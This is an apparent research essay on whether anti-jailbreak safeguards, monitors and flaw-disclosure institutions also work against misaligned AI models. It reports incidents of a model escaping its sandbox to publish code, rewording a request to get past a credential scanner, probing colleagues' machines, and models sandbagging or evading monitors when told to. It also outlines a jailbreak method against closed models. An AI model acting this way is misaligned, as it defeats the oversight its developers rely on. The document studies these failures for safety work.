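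The accident studies also fit misuse and misalignment poorly because hazards such as ice on a wing don't adapt when an airline improves its de-icing, whereas attackers respond to new defences and a sufficiently capable misaligned model might too. The evidence from software and hospitals is closer because it includes human attackers. None of the studies covers an adversary that the organisation itself has trained and whose later versions may learn from the organisation's records of past failures.

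Outsiders could still test whether a developer is learning, but they would have to compare successive models at the same age and after the same amount of testing, because people need time to explore a new model. Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010), in *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, call the period between a program's release and the discovery of its first flaws a honeymoon. If nobody breaks a new model in its first week, that may only be because testers do not know it well yet. Better evidence of learning would be that skilled testers took longer to break each new model, including with kinds of attack that its developer had never seen.

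## Do the technical defences carry over to more capable models?

Developers have to retrain or replace some safeguards whenever they release a new model. The methods, training examples and procedures behind those safeguards can last longer. They will help control later systems if they still work when models are more capable and when the threat comes from the model rather than the user.

### How developers train a misuse classifier

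*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a method for training a classifier from written rules that describe harmful and permitted kinds of content. Anthropic calls these rules a constitution. Researchers use them to generate many artificial requests and answers, vary these examples, add a large pool of harmless text, and train the classifier to tell harmful exchanges from harmless ones. When a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples. Neither the rules nor the procedure depends on which model the classifier protects.

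The original system had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Further testing showed that a harmful answer can look harmless to a classifier that cannot see the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an *exchange classifier*, which keeps assessing the answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it.

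This used about 50% more computing power, so they added a cheap first check. In the version they built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the first check is a *linear probe*, a simple formula that uses the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while producing text. After each word or part of a word, the probe calculates

p = σ(w·ψ + b),

where ψ is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned in training and b is a constant. The function σ turns the total into a number between 0 and 1, and p is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. The system averages the totals over neighbouring words so that one odd word does not set off an alarm.

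A probe needs little extra computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. For one medium-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word fragment, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. A separate classifier examines an exchange only when the probe's score is high, and the system then combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the separate classifier, and the complete system flagged 0.05% for refusal. Stacked safeguards need to make different mistakes, and the probe's mistakes had less in common with a separate classifier's than two separate classifiers' mistakes had with each other.

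The trained probe doesn't carry over, because activations differ between models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a similar safeguard that pauses an answer while a second check tests whether it is harmful. OpenAI has to train and tune this safeguard separately for each model.

### False alarms and safety margins

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests, it would catch 99 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. About 99% of its 10,098 alarms would be false.

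Even if the classifier caught all 100 harmful requests, 99% of its alarms would still be false. But if it also flagged only 0.05% of harmless requests, it would raise about 500 false alarms, and about one alarm in six would be correct.

Repeated alarms are much stronger evidence against an account than a single alarm. Suppose that 1 account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker who sends only harmful requests, and that everyone else sends only harmless ones. Each alarm from the original classifier makes the odds that the account is hostile 99 times higher. The probability that it is hostile is about 1% after one alarm, 50% after two and 99% after three. This calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes are independent. They often won't be, because a virologist who sets off one false alarm will probably set off others. OpenAI therefore puts accounts that cross a risk threshold through further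 automated review, and sometimes human review, before restricting them.

A classifier gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score at which to block it. Blocking at a lower score creates what Anthropic calls a safety margin, in which it refuses requests that are probably harmless because they are too similar to harmful ones. For Fable 5, the company divided security work into four categories: prohibited (e.g. ransomware), high-risk (e.g. writing exploits), low-risk (e.g. finding flaws that other tools can already find) and benign (e.g. debugging). It would prefer to allow most low-risk work, but the safety margin blocks much of it.

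If a wider margin in the earlier example raised the catch rate from 99% to 99.9% and the false alarm rate from 1% to 3%, the classifier would miss an average of 0.1 harmful requests per million requests instead of one, but would flag about 20,000 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile if a single missed request could help someone build a weapon, but not if the worst it could produce was an insult.

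Developers can also make false alarms less disruptive. The cyber safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. Users of ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, can easily retry a blocked request on a less capable model, so the stricter blocking gives them somewhat worse results but doesn't always stop their work.

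### Rapid response to new jailbreaks

Rapid response means detecting a new jailbreak soon after someone starts using it, then blocking it and close variations on it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael et al., 2024) tested how few examples a developer needs to do this. The researchers started with one successful example of each of six known types of jailbreak. A language model wrote 1,000 variations on each type, and the researchers retrained a classifier on these variations and a collection of harmless requests.

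Averaged over three target models, the success rate of further attacks fell by 99.6% for the same types of jailbreak and by 93.6% for modified versions that the classifier had not encountered. The classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. Generating more variations improved the results greatly, while using a more capable model to write them helped only modestly. A developer with enough computing power can therefore get much of the improvement by generating more variations.

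The method works only if somebody can recognise a successful jailbreak after it happens and respond before the attacker has done too much damage. A 93.6% reduction is valuable if an attacker needs hundreds of successful requests, but it comes too late if one is enough. Peng and colleagues point out that developers can speed up detection but have much less influence over how many successes an attacker needs.

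### The record across model generations

Cunningham and colleagues tested four successive designs by paying people to break them. Testers had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a high-risk flaw if it produced answers to more than five of them with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 100,000 attempts | Computing cost (old system = 100) |
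|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 150 |
| Two-stage classifiers | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 28 |
| Probe plus classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 3.5 |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design. The one high-risk flaw took 30 hours to find, and nobody found a jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. The cost has clearly fallen, which matters for control because a developer is more likely to monitor everything if monitoring is nearly free.

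The improvement in robustness is less certain because testers found so few flaws. If the final design had been as weak as the oldest one, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Paid testers also do not represent the best attackers. They found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions for the two-stage design, but experts outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools.

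The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares how long the institute's experts took to break two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier system's safeguards against biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness, and more than seven hours to develop a new attack on the later one. The institute doesn't name the systems, so the difference may partly reflect two companies' priorities rather than one company's progress. By the time of the report, the institute had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

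The gains were also uneven. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports one comparison in which safeguards against biological misuse took five hours to defeat, while those against other harmful content took 10 minutes. Preventing hacking has since become a higher priority. When the institute tested GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but the version it gave the institute had a configuration error, so the institute could not confirm that the final safeguards worked.

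OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6. The best one it found initially succeeded on 10% of a set of hacking tasks, and on none after OpenAI improved the safeguards. Yet the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, often within hours, and expected to find more. Its testers had more help than real attackers would. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and its exact policy wording, and they learned immediately how the classifiers labelled each attempt. The speed of their jailbreaks therefore doesn't establish that GPT-5.6's safeguards were weaker than GPT-5.5's.

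A jailbreak can also make a model less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions, one jailbreak lowered its score from 74% to 49% and another lowered it to 32%. But this protection is unreliable. With blocking switched off, OpenAI's automatically discovered jailbreak reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's score on hacking tasks only from 83.6% to 83.0%.

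#### Does greater capability bring greater robustness?

FAR.AI's 2024 experiments, which Gleave described in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, found that increasing a model's size did little by itself to help it resist attacks, though larger models benefited more than smaller ones from training to resist them. Those models were tiny by current standards, but later evidence from much more capable models supports the same conclusion. Using results from a public attack competition, the UK AI Security Institute found that a model's score on a standard test of ability explained less than 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack (R² = 0.097). It attributes most of the variation to how much effort developers put into their defences.

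Deliberate effort has continued to help. In a set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 91.5% of requests, compared with Sol's 59%, so it failed about a fifth as often. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) credits new training techniques for the improvement. But progress can also reverse, as it did in OpenAI's tests of the most severe biological requests, where the models' own refusals became slightly less reliable, falling from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

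Alexander Panfilov and colleagues found in 2025 that an AI attacker's success depends on how capable it is relative to its target, and drops sharply once the target is more capable. This suggests that strong models can resist weak attackers, but if the same pattern holds for monitors, a weak monitor would probably struggle to oversee a strong model.

Together these results show that safeguards have improved. Attacks that once took minutes now take hours on the best-defended products, and easy, well-known techniques work on fewer of them. But expert attackers improve too, so developers still have to defend against new attacks. OpenAI uses some of the same outside red teams for successive launches and says they build up knowledge and techniques over time. The extra time and effort an attack now takes deters a person who has limited time and can lose an account, but it may not stop a model that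 can work for days.

### Which parts work against a misaligned model?

Several parts of a product's defences can serve both purposes, but most need some adaptation.

| Part | Against a hostile user | Against a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Keeps requests and answers for each account | Must also cover reasoning, commands and file access wherever the model runs |
| Classifiers | Detect harmful content | Must detect unauthorised conduct, even if the content is harmless |
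| Action review | Holds back risky steps by a hijacked agent | Holds back the same steps, whatever caused them |
| Escalation | Alerts staff who can restrict an account | Must alert staff who can stop a research run |
| Rapid response | Turns known jailbreaks into training examples | Turns known failures into tests, if someone detects them |
| Bans, identity checks and vetted access | Make attacks riskier and limit who gets dangerous help | Have little use when there is no outside user |

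Action review probably needs the least change, because a rule that stops an agent from deleting a database works the same way whether a malicious web page misled the agent or the agent planned the deletion itself. Classifiers need more change. When OpenAI's long-running model escaped its sandbox to publish its work, the code it published was harmless, so a classifier for weapons or malware would have had nothing to detect. To catch this, a monitor would have needed to compare the action with the instruction to post only to Slack.

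Another difficulty is that training examples are harder to get for serious misalignment than for jailbreaks. A company can pay people to attempt jailbreaks, and Cunningham and colleagues tested their probe on about 7,000 exchanges produced this way. Real cases of serious misalignment are scarce, so researchers usually have to instruct or train a model to misbehave. A detector that works on these staged cases may not work on real ones.

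The UK AI Security Institute encountered this problem when it tried to detect *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test. It tried probes similar to those used against misuse, along with monitors that read a model's answers and reasoning. On small models, the probes worked on both easy and hard tasks, while the monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder. Both methods became less accurate when a larger model had to complete a complicated task with outside tools. One possible reason is that models make more unintentional mistakes on hard tasks, which a monitor can confuse with deliberate failure. Sandbagging was also harder to detect in models trained to imitate weaker ones than in models told to underperform. The institute had not yet found a model that sandbagged without being told or trained to, so these experiments measure how well the methods detect induced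 sandbagging.

The user's role also changes. Misuse safeguards treat the user as a possible attacker, whereas misalignment safeguards often rely on the user to supervise. If Astra's misalignment monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI may ask the user to review the action before the model continues. This is sensible when an agent has done more than an honest user wanted, but it would be useless if the user wanted the harmful action. A developer therefore has to determine whether it is dealing with misuse or misalignment before deciding whom to alert.

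### Monitoring OpenAI's coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its employees use. Its main monitor was GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of its most capable models at the time, which reviewed everything an agent had read and done, along with all its reasoning. This resembles the misuse monitor on OpenAI's products, where one model identifies conversations on sensitive topics and a reasoning model then judges them. But the internal monitor covered nearly all coding sessions, whatever their topic.

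SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the system had run for five months and reviewed tens of millions of sessions. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them because OpenAI's staff were deliberately testing the system. Staff responsible for safety oversight and security incidents reviewed these conversations. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

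Judging by these numbers, false alarms need not make internal monitoring unworkable. If OpenAI reviewed at least 20 million sessions, the monitor raised a moderate alert in no more than 0.005% of them. Even if every alert had been wrong, staff would have had only about seven a day to examine. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1% of sessions would have produced at least 200,000 false alerts.

The low count is much weaker evidence of how much the monitor missed. OpenAI found that the monitor had flagged every case that employees reported separately, and others. But employees tend to report misbehaviour they can see, and a monitor could detect all of it while missing an agent that concealed its actions. OpenAI's deliberate tests are better evidence of whether the monitor catches concealed misbehaviour, provided the testers try as hard to deceive it as outside red teams try to defeat a product's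 safeguards.

Using one of the most capable models as a monitor avoids having a weak model watch a strong one, but it creates another problem if the monitor and the agent are versions of the same model. They may share blind spots, or the monitor may fail to report misconduct by a model like itself. OpenAI also ran older models as monitors, which reduces this risk if they make different mistakes.

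In March, the system reviewed sessions after the fact, so OpenAI could use it to learn from misbehaviour but not to prevent it. OpenAI hoped that a faster version might eventually check actions before an agent took them. The monitor covered nearly all coding sessions, but it did not cover training runs or capability tests that nobody had connected to it.

### A model that outlasted its tests

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why the company's existing tests missed the behaviour of the model that escaped its sandbox. The tests suited models that worked for shorter periods and gave up at obstacles. A model that keeps trying for hours has more opportunities to take an unwanted action and can reach situations that a short test never creates.

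OpenAI had relied partly on such limits before. Its assessment of GPT-5.5 found no evidence that the model had the long-range autonomy needed to copy itself out of the company or sabotage research, and cited the model's difficulty in keeping to a goal during internal use. The long-running model was designed to overcome that difficulty. A safety argument based on what a model can't do no longer holds once developers train the next model to do it, even if every safeguard works as well as before.

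In another case, the long-running model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions from the server that scored its work. A scanner blocked the first attempt because it contained a login credential. The model then changed its approach to avoid the scanner, and wrote that this was why in both its comments to the user and its reasoning. OpenAI concluded that a sequence of steps could be unacceptable even if each step looked acceptable, so its new monitor reviews the whole session.

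Anthropic's researchers had learned something similar about misuse when examining requests and answers together cut the rate of serious flaws by about half. OpenAI's production safeguards now also look for patterns across separate conversations. Hostile users and misaligned models can both spread harm over several harmless-looking pieces, whichever classifier is used.

The alarm thresholds do not carry over so easily. Suppose a monitor checks each action separately and wrongly flags 0.05% of them. In a session of 2,000 actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9995²⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. To keep that chance below 5%, the monitor could wrongly flag at most about 1 action in 39,000. OpenAI made the first version of its monitor cautious and has been tuning it to interrupt less. Users can let a session continue after a false alarm, but if most alarms they see are false, they may start approving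 everything.

OpenAI repaired the model by following the same steps as rapid response to a jailbreak. It built tests from the failures, and better results on those tests led to safer behaviour in use. In the several weeks after it restored access, OpenAI observed no serious circumvention of its safeguards.

Some of the actions that the new safeguards missed in replayed sessions are more worrying than their "low-severity" label suggests. In one session, the model explored other running machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it tried to kill every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out before it could run. The model may only have been trying to clear a fault. But a rating that gives much weight to the lack of damage will understate what could happen when the same behaviour succeeds,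 just as NASA underestimated the danger of the foam that struck Atlantis.

Detecting an action also doesn't always allow a company to undo it. OpenAI quickly withdrew the code that its model had published on GitHub, but other participants in the public contest had already seen it. They used the method in a series of record-breaking entries, and another company's model, Claude Opus 4.7, also used it in an entry. Nobody was harmed, and the contest may have benefited, but withdrawing the code would have been just as ineffective if it had contained a password or a dangerous design.

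### More robust but harder to monitor

*Path to Astra* treats malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model as separate routes to serious cyber harm. To guard against the second, OpenAI had by September 2026 given the product classifiers similar to those it used internally. They check the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this monitoring covers all external use of Astra in which the model can operate tools, and it uses significant computing power.

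Here the transfer ran from internal control to products, whereas supporters of security work usually describe the reverse. The product work may still build capacity for control, because customers probably give agents more varied tasks than employees do and so expose more false alarms. This benefit depends on OpenAI continuing to develop the two systems together.

Astra also shows that a model can become harder to jailbreak and harder to monitor at the same time, so a company that tracks only jailbreaks can miss the decline in monitoring. Astra resisted jailbreaks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When told to evade monitoring, it could underperform in tests undetected and sometimes carried out sabotage tasks that the monitors missed. These results came mostly from tests that told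 the model to evade its monitors, and OpenAI found no sign that it was hiding coded messages in its reasoning.

The decline makes other good results harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol committed 100 violations and the monitor caught 80. Astra would receive half as many flags, 40, if it committed 50 violations and the monitor still caught 80% of them, or if it committed 100 and the monitor caught only 40%.

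Tests that record what a model does, without relying on its reasoning, can help distinguish between these explanations. In one OpenAI test, each task began just after an automatic reviewer had rejected an action, and a model failed if it retried a similar command or bypassed the reviewer. Astra never tried to get around the reviewer, which supports the view that its behaviour had improved, but it may have recognised the situation as a test. Developers can also measure the monitor by planting known violations among ordinary sessions and counting how many it catches. They would have to repeat this for every new model, because a monitor that caught 80% of one model's violations may catch far fewer of its successor's.

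## Do disclosure and testing institutions fit the later problem?

Outside testers can catch failures that a developer's own monitors miss, but only if they have access to the model, have somewhere to send what they find, and trust the recipient to judge it fairly. In June 2026 the United States had no agreed procedure for judging a serious jailbreak, and a dispute over one such jailbreak kept Claude Fable 5 offline for nearly three weeks.

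### The dispute over Fable 5

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strict safeguards. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to selected organisations in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. According to CNAS, Anthropic's own documentation recorded that the UK AI Security Institute had within hours developed a jailbreak that worked on Fable in single exchanges, and had within days extended it to an agent's longer tasks.

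Amazon's report had a far greater effect. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* attributes the administration's alarm to a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and to worries about Chinese access to Mythos. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, inside or outside the country. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) notes that the order covered Anthropic's non-citizen staff. Officials had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model in this way.

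The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and about the evidence for it. Anthropic at first described "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak" for which it had received only verbal evidence. CNAS gives an account less favourable to the company, in which the order came after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access.

Anthropic then showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty and now runs Luta Security. She said Anthropic was not paying her. Willison quotes her as saying that "the prompts worked because they were defensive requests". Security teams constantly ask a model to find a flaw, fix it and test the fix, and the test may require code that exploits the flaw. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Its organiser, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos,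 said the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. The administration was calling the outside expert Anthropic had consulted a "radical Democrat".

Both sides could have been partly right. Anthropic found that weaker models could produce the same output as the jailbreak. Officials may have been more concerned about what else a similar trick could unlock, because Fable shares its underlying model with Mythos. One harmless result doesn't rule that out, although Anthropic said the technique had exposed none of Mythos's unique abilities. A neutral laboratory could have tried variations on the prompt and run them on several companies' models. Without such a laboratory, each side relied on experts the other had reason to distrust.

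The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic trained its new classifier. Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". Moussouris had warned that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and the classifier does block more ordinary coding requests.

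### What the episode left behind

After the dispute, Anthropic started a new reporting programme on HackerOne, a platform that companies use to receive reports of flaws. Anyone can submit a cyber jailbreak of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, but the programme doesn't pay for reports. Submitters can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and they can warn other developers whose models have the same weakness.

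Anthropic will also start deploying preliminary defences as soon as its promised round-the-clock team confirms a jailbreak of the most severe kind, such as one attackers are using to cripple a power grid.

Anthropic's promises to the government go further. It will give officials early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It will also notify officials of significant jailbreaks and let them test the repairs. The crisis expanded an existing arrangement, as Anthropic and the government had already collaborated on testing for nearly two years.

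#### Scoring a jailbreak

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale is the easiest product of the episode to reuse, because assessors can apply it to any company's model. Suppose a tester gets a model to write attacks on three common kinds of website flaw by presenting the request as part of an automated software test.

The assessors start with capability gain, where the top score of 4 goes to output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up. Half the attacks fail, and a user needs expertise to tell which ones work, so they might give this technique a 2. They would score breadth well above zero because the technique works on three kinds of flaw, whereas one that worked on only a single vulnerability would score zero. Ease of weaponisation would be high if the prompt worked on the first try for someone with no special skill at using language models. Discoverability would be zero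 as long as a trusted tester had told only the developer.

If somebody posts a jailbreak prompt online, its discoverability score rises from zero to the maximum, although the model's behaviour hasn't changed. If a freely available model can already write the same attacks, the capability gain score falls to zero and the assessors stop there. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* that Anthropic's examples range from 0, for a database attack copied from common tutorials, to 4, for a public prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many kinds of attack.

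The behaviour that Amazon reported would score low, perhaps zero, on capability gain under Anthropic's tests. Anthropic thus drafted a scale that supports its side of the argument. The criterion is still reasonable, and CNAS had independently proposed giving little weight to capabilities that are already available. But the score depends heavily on who decides which other tools count as available.

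Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares Anthropic's draft system for scoring jailbreaks with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years the US government set repair deadlines by CVSS scores, even though they don't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. It now uses a method that takes more account of these factors. Anthropic's draft has a similar gap, since a jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot can get the same score as a jailbreak of an agent that runs a company's servers. The gap matters more for control than for misuse, because the harm an agent can do by itself depends mostly on what it can reach.

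Resilient Cyber also objects to developers owning the scale that grades their products, and would prefer a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that sets standards for software security. OWASP is drafting its own AI scoring system, which includes misaligned agents. (The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project.)

Interest in a common scale has continued since the crisis. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system in November that covers capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. An industry-wide scale would make it harder for each company to use its own definition of a serious jailbreak, though the companies would still be grading themselves.

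### How software handles a shared flaw

Software companies faced the same problem decades ago. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), part of Carnegie Mellon University, has taken reports of flaws from anyone who finds them. Its staff check each report, identify other companies whose products have the same flaw, and warn them privately. They agree on a date by which everyone should have a fix, then publish an advisory, so no single company can suppress the finding indefinitely.

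In Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny, who works on threat analysis at the university, explains why a coordinator such as CERT/CC is useful for AI. Someone who finds a flaw in one model rarely checks whether every other model has it too. CERT/CC can do that, and can give the flaw a public identification number so that companies building on an affected model learn about it.

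*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, by Longpre and Appel, summarises a 2025 proposal by 34 researchers for a similar centre for AI. People who find flaws would submit a standard report that includes how often the bad output appears. Developers would promise not to sue researchers who follow agreed rules. A Disclosure Coordination Center would send each report to everyone who needs it, set a publication date and handle requests for more time.

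Such requests would be common. If five developers share a flaw and each has a 90% chance of fixing it within 30 days, the chance that all five finish in time is 0.9⁵, or 59%, assuming their delays are independent. With ten developers, it is 35%. When some miss the deadline, someone has to decide whether users of the repaired models should wait for an explanation until the slowest developer finishes.

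#### Twelve ways to report a flaw

Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 existing reporting systems while designing FLARE-AI. Nine had a route to public disclosure and eight coordinated with other organisations, but only three let people report anonymously. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Many AI researchers didn't know that developers had reporting channels, and even more didn't know about CERT/CC. They found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw.

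FLARE-AI lets someone write a single report for many recipients. The reporter first answers three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the last question is yes, the reporter gets instructions for contacting the proper authorities, because possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. Only six fields are required, and the longest version of the form has about 30.

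Once the reporter names the affected model, the software suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report. The reporter chooses among them, or downloads the report and sends it privately. The system doesn't keep a copy by default, which reduces the risk of attackers stealing a central store of unfixed flaws.

*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes a flaw-reporting system that its creators released on 1 July 2026, the day Fable 5 returned. The paper acknowledged that the system was still a demonstration and delivered reports to only a few organisations. CERT/CC was among those connecting to it. Notifying a dozen organisations separately could take a day or more of filling in forms, so even partial delivery should save some work. No published figures show whether people report more flaws as a result.

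#### Where reports go missing

Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Both run paid programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks, but researchers must be admitted and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid participants from disclosing a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. OpenAI's confidentiality terms cover all findings and communications. Participants who discover that the same prompt works on a rival's model can't be sure they are allowed to warn the rival.

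Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their disclosure programmes, where they have them. Google instead directs people to the feedback buttons in its product. A user can label an answer "Offensive/Unsafe", but has nowhere to describe the method that produced it and gets no acknowledgement.

Google and SpaceXAI also made the two models with weaker safeguards in FAR.AI's July comparison. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that attackers could reliably break Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 for under $300 each. Four models are too few to show that poor reporting channels cause weak safeguards, and a company that gives jailbreaks low priority would probably neglect both.

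Developers also grade the reports themselves, often using criteria they don't publish. FAR.AI has personal contacts at many of these companies, but still finds that they dispute the severity of what it reports and decide alone when to act. Outsiders without those contacts have even less influence.

Some secrecy is necessary, since a prompt that gets a model to give weapons advice is dangerous until every affected developer has blocked it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would therefore keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential, but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. They would also let researchers warn governments and other affected developers. For the longer term, they want an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, grade them, coordinate repairs and publish statistics on how long each company takes.

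#### A government process

CNAS wants the US government to do much of this work. Under its plan, CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA), which has expertise in codes and hacking, would receive reports of jailbreaks, reproduce the jailbreaks and test them on models across the industry. They would rate each jailbreak by how widely it works, how long a task it keeps working through, how dangerous the unlocked material is and how many people can obtain it. The rating would guide the response, which could range from a patch to identity checks or withdrawing the model.

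The two agencies would also meet developers every month, because the balance between attack and defence can shift quickly. In February 2026, for example, the UK AI Security Institute published a new method for attacking closed models. An attacker can usually see only whether such a model refused, not how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. The institute's method adds random distortions to a batch of forbidden requests until some get through, and uses the share that succeeds as a score. The attacker then gradually removes the distortions while improving a piece of added text to keep the score high, until the text gets the undistorted requests through.

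A standing process would probably have shortened the Fable dispute. If CAISI rather than Anthropic had compared Fable with other models within a few days, both sides could have argued about the same results. Officials could still have ordered a shutdown, but they would have had to explain why those results justified it.

The government had already started on part of this. An executive order of 2 June, ten days before the export controls, provided for several agencies to share a clearinghouse for cybersecurity vulnerabilities. Axios expected the clearinghouse to sort reports of threats to AI models, including jailbreaks and prompt injection. Anthropic has promised to take part. But the clearinghouse wasn't working in time for the Fable report, and Axios noted that several cybersecurity staff had recently left the White House.

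Outsiders may also find the government's work hard to assess. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that the White House announced a framework in August for evaluating the most capable models but did not publish it. Secrecy can protect test questions and classified methods, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the tests cover misaligned behaviour.

### Would these institutions catch a misaligned model?

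Nearly all of these arrangements started with jailbreaks or software flaws in products. The later problem may involve a model that misbehaves without an attacker, is used only inside the company that developed it, or shares a weakness with other companies' models.

| Institution | Misaligned behaviour | Internal models | Flaws shared by several developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale | No, because it measures help to an attacker | Only if someone jailbreaks one | Does not count affected developers |
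| Fable 5 reporting programme | No | No | Reporters may warn other developers |
| Anthropic's promised government testing | Not explicitly | Only before a broad release | Testers could compare models |
| CERT/CC | If it creates a security flaw | Only if an insider reports it | Yes |
| FLARE-AI | Yes | Only if an insider reports it | Yes, though delivery is limited |
| CNAS's proposed process | No | No | Yes |
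| Federal clearinghouse | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Yes, if serious enough | Yes | Reports go to the state, not to other developers |

#### Misbehaviour without an attacker

The severity scale fails most clearly on the case of OpenAI's long-running model, which broke out of its sandbox to publish its work but gave no attacker any new capability. Assessors using the scale would score the capability gain as zero, stop there, and rate the escape as informational. This is not a criticism of the scale as a way to rate jailbreaks, but a company that used it to rank all its safety reports would put an escaped model at the bottom.

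FLARE-AI fits better because it defines a flaw broadly. A user whose agent deleted files without permission could report the deletion and answer no to the question about bad intentions. The system could therefore collect early examples of misalignment from the millions of people who use agents, if they recognise what they have seen.

Public testing still concentrates on misuse. In December the testing company Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that measures whether models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index as a first step, and notes that recent incidents involved models pursuing their goals too persistently, which a test of refusals doesn't measure.

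Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, another public set of tests, does include misbehaviour. It records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. The tracker has cheating results for 20 models, compared with 54 for safeguards against chemical weapons, so this kind of testing now exists but is less developed. An organisation that already runs every new model through a set of jailbreak tests can add a test of cheating with fairly little extra work. The tracker is one of the better examples of an outside institution extending its work from misuse to misalignment.

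#### Models that outsiders cannot reach

Members of the public can't report problems with a model they have never used. Employees could report them through a public channel, but they might break their contracts or expose trade secrets by doing so.

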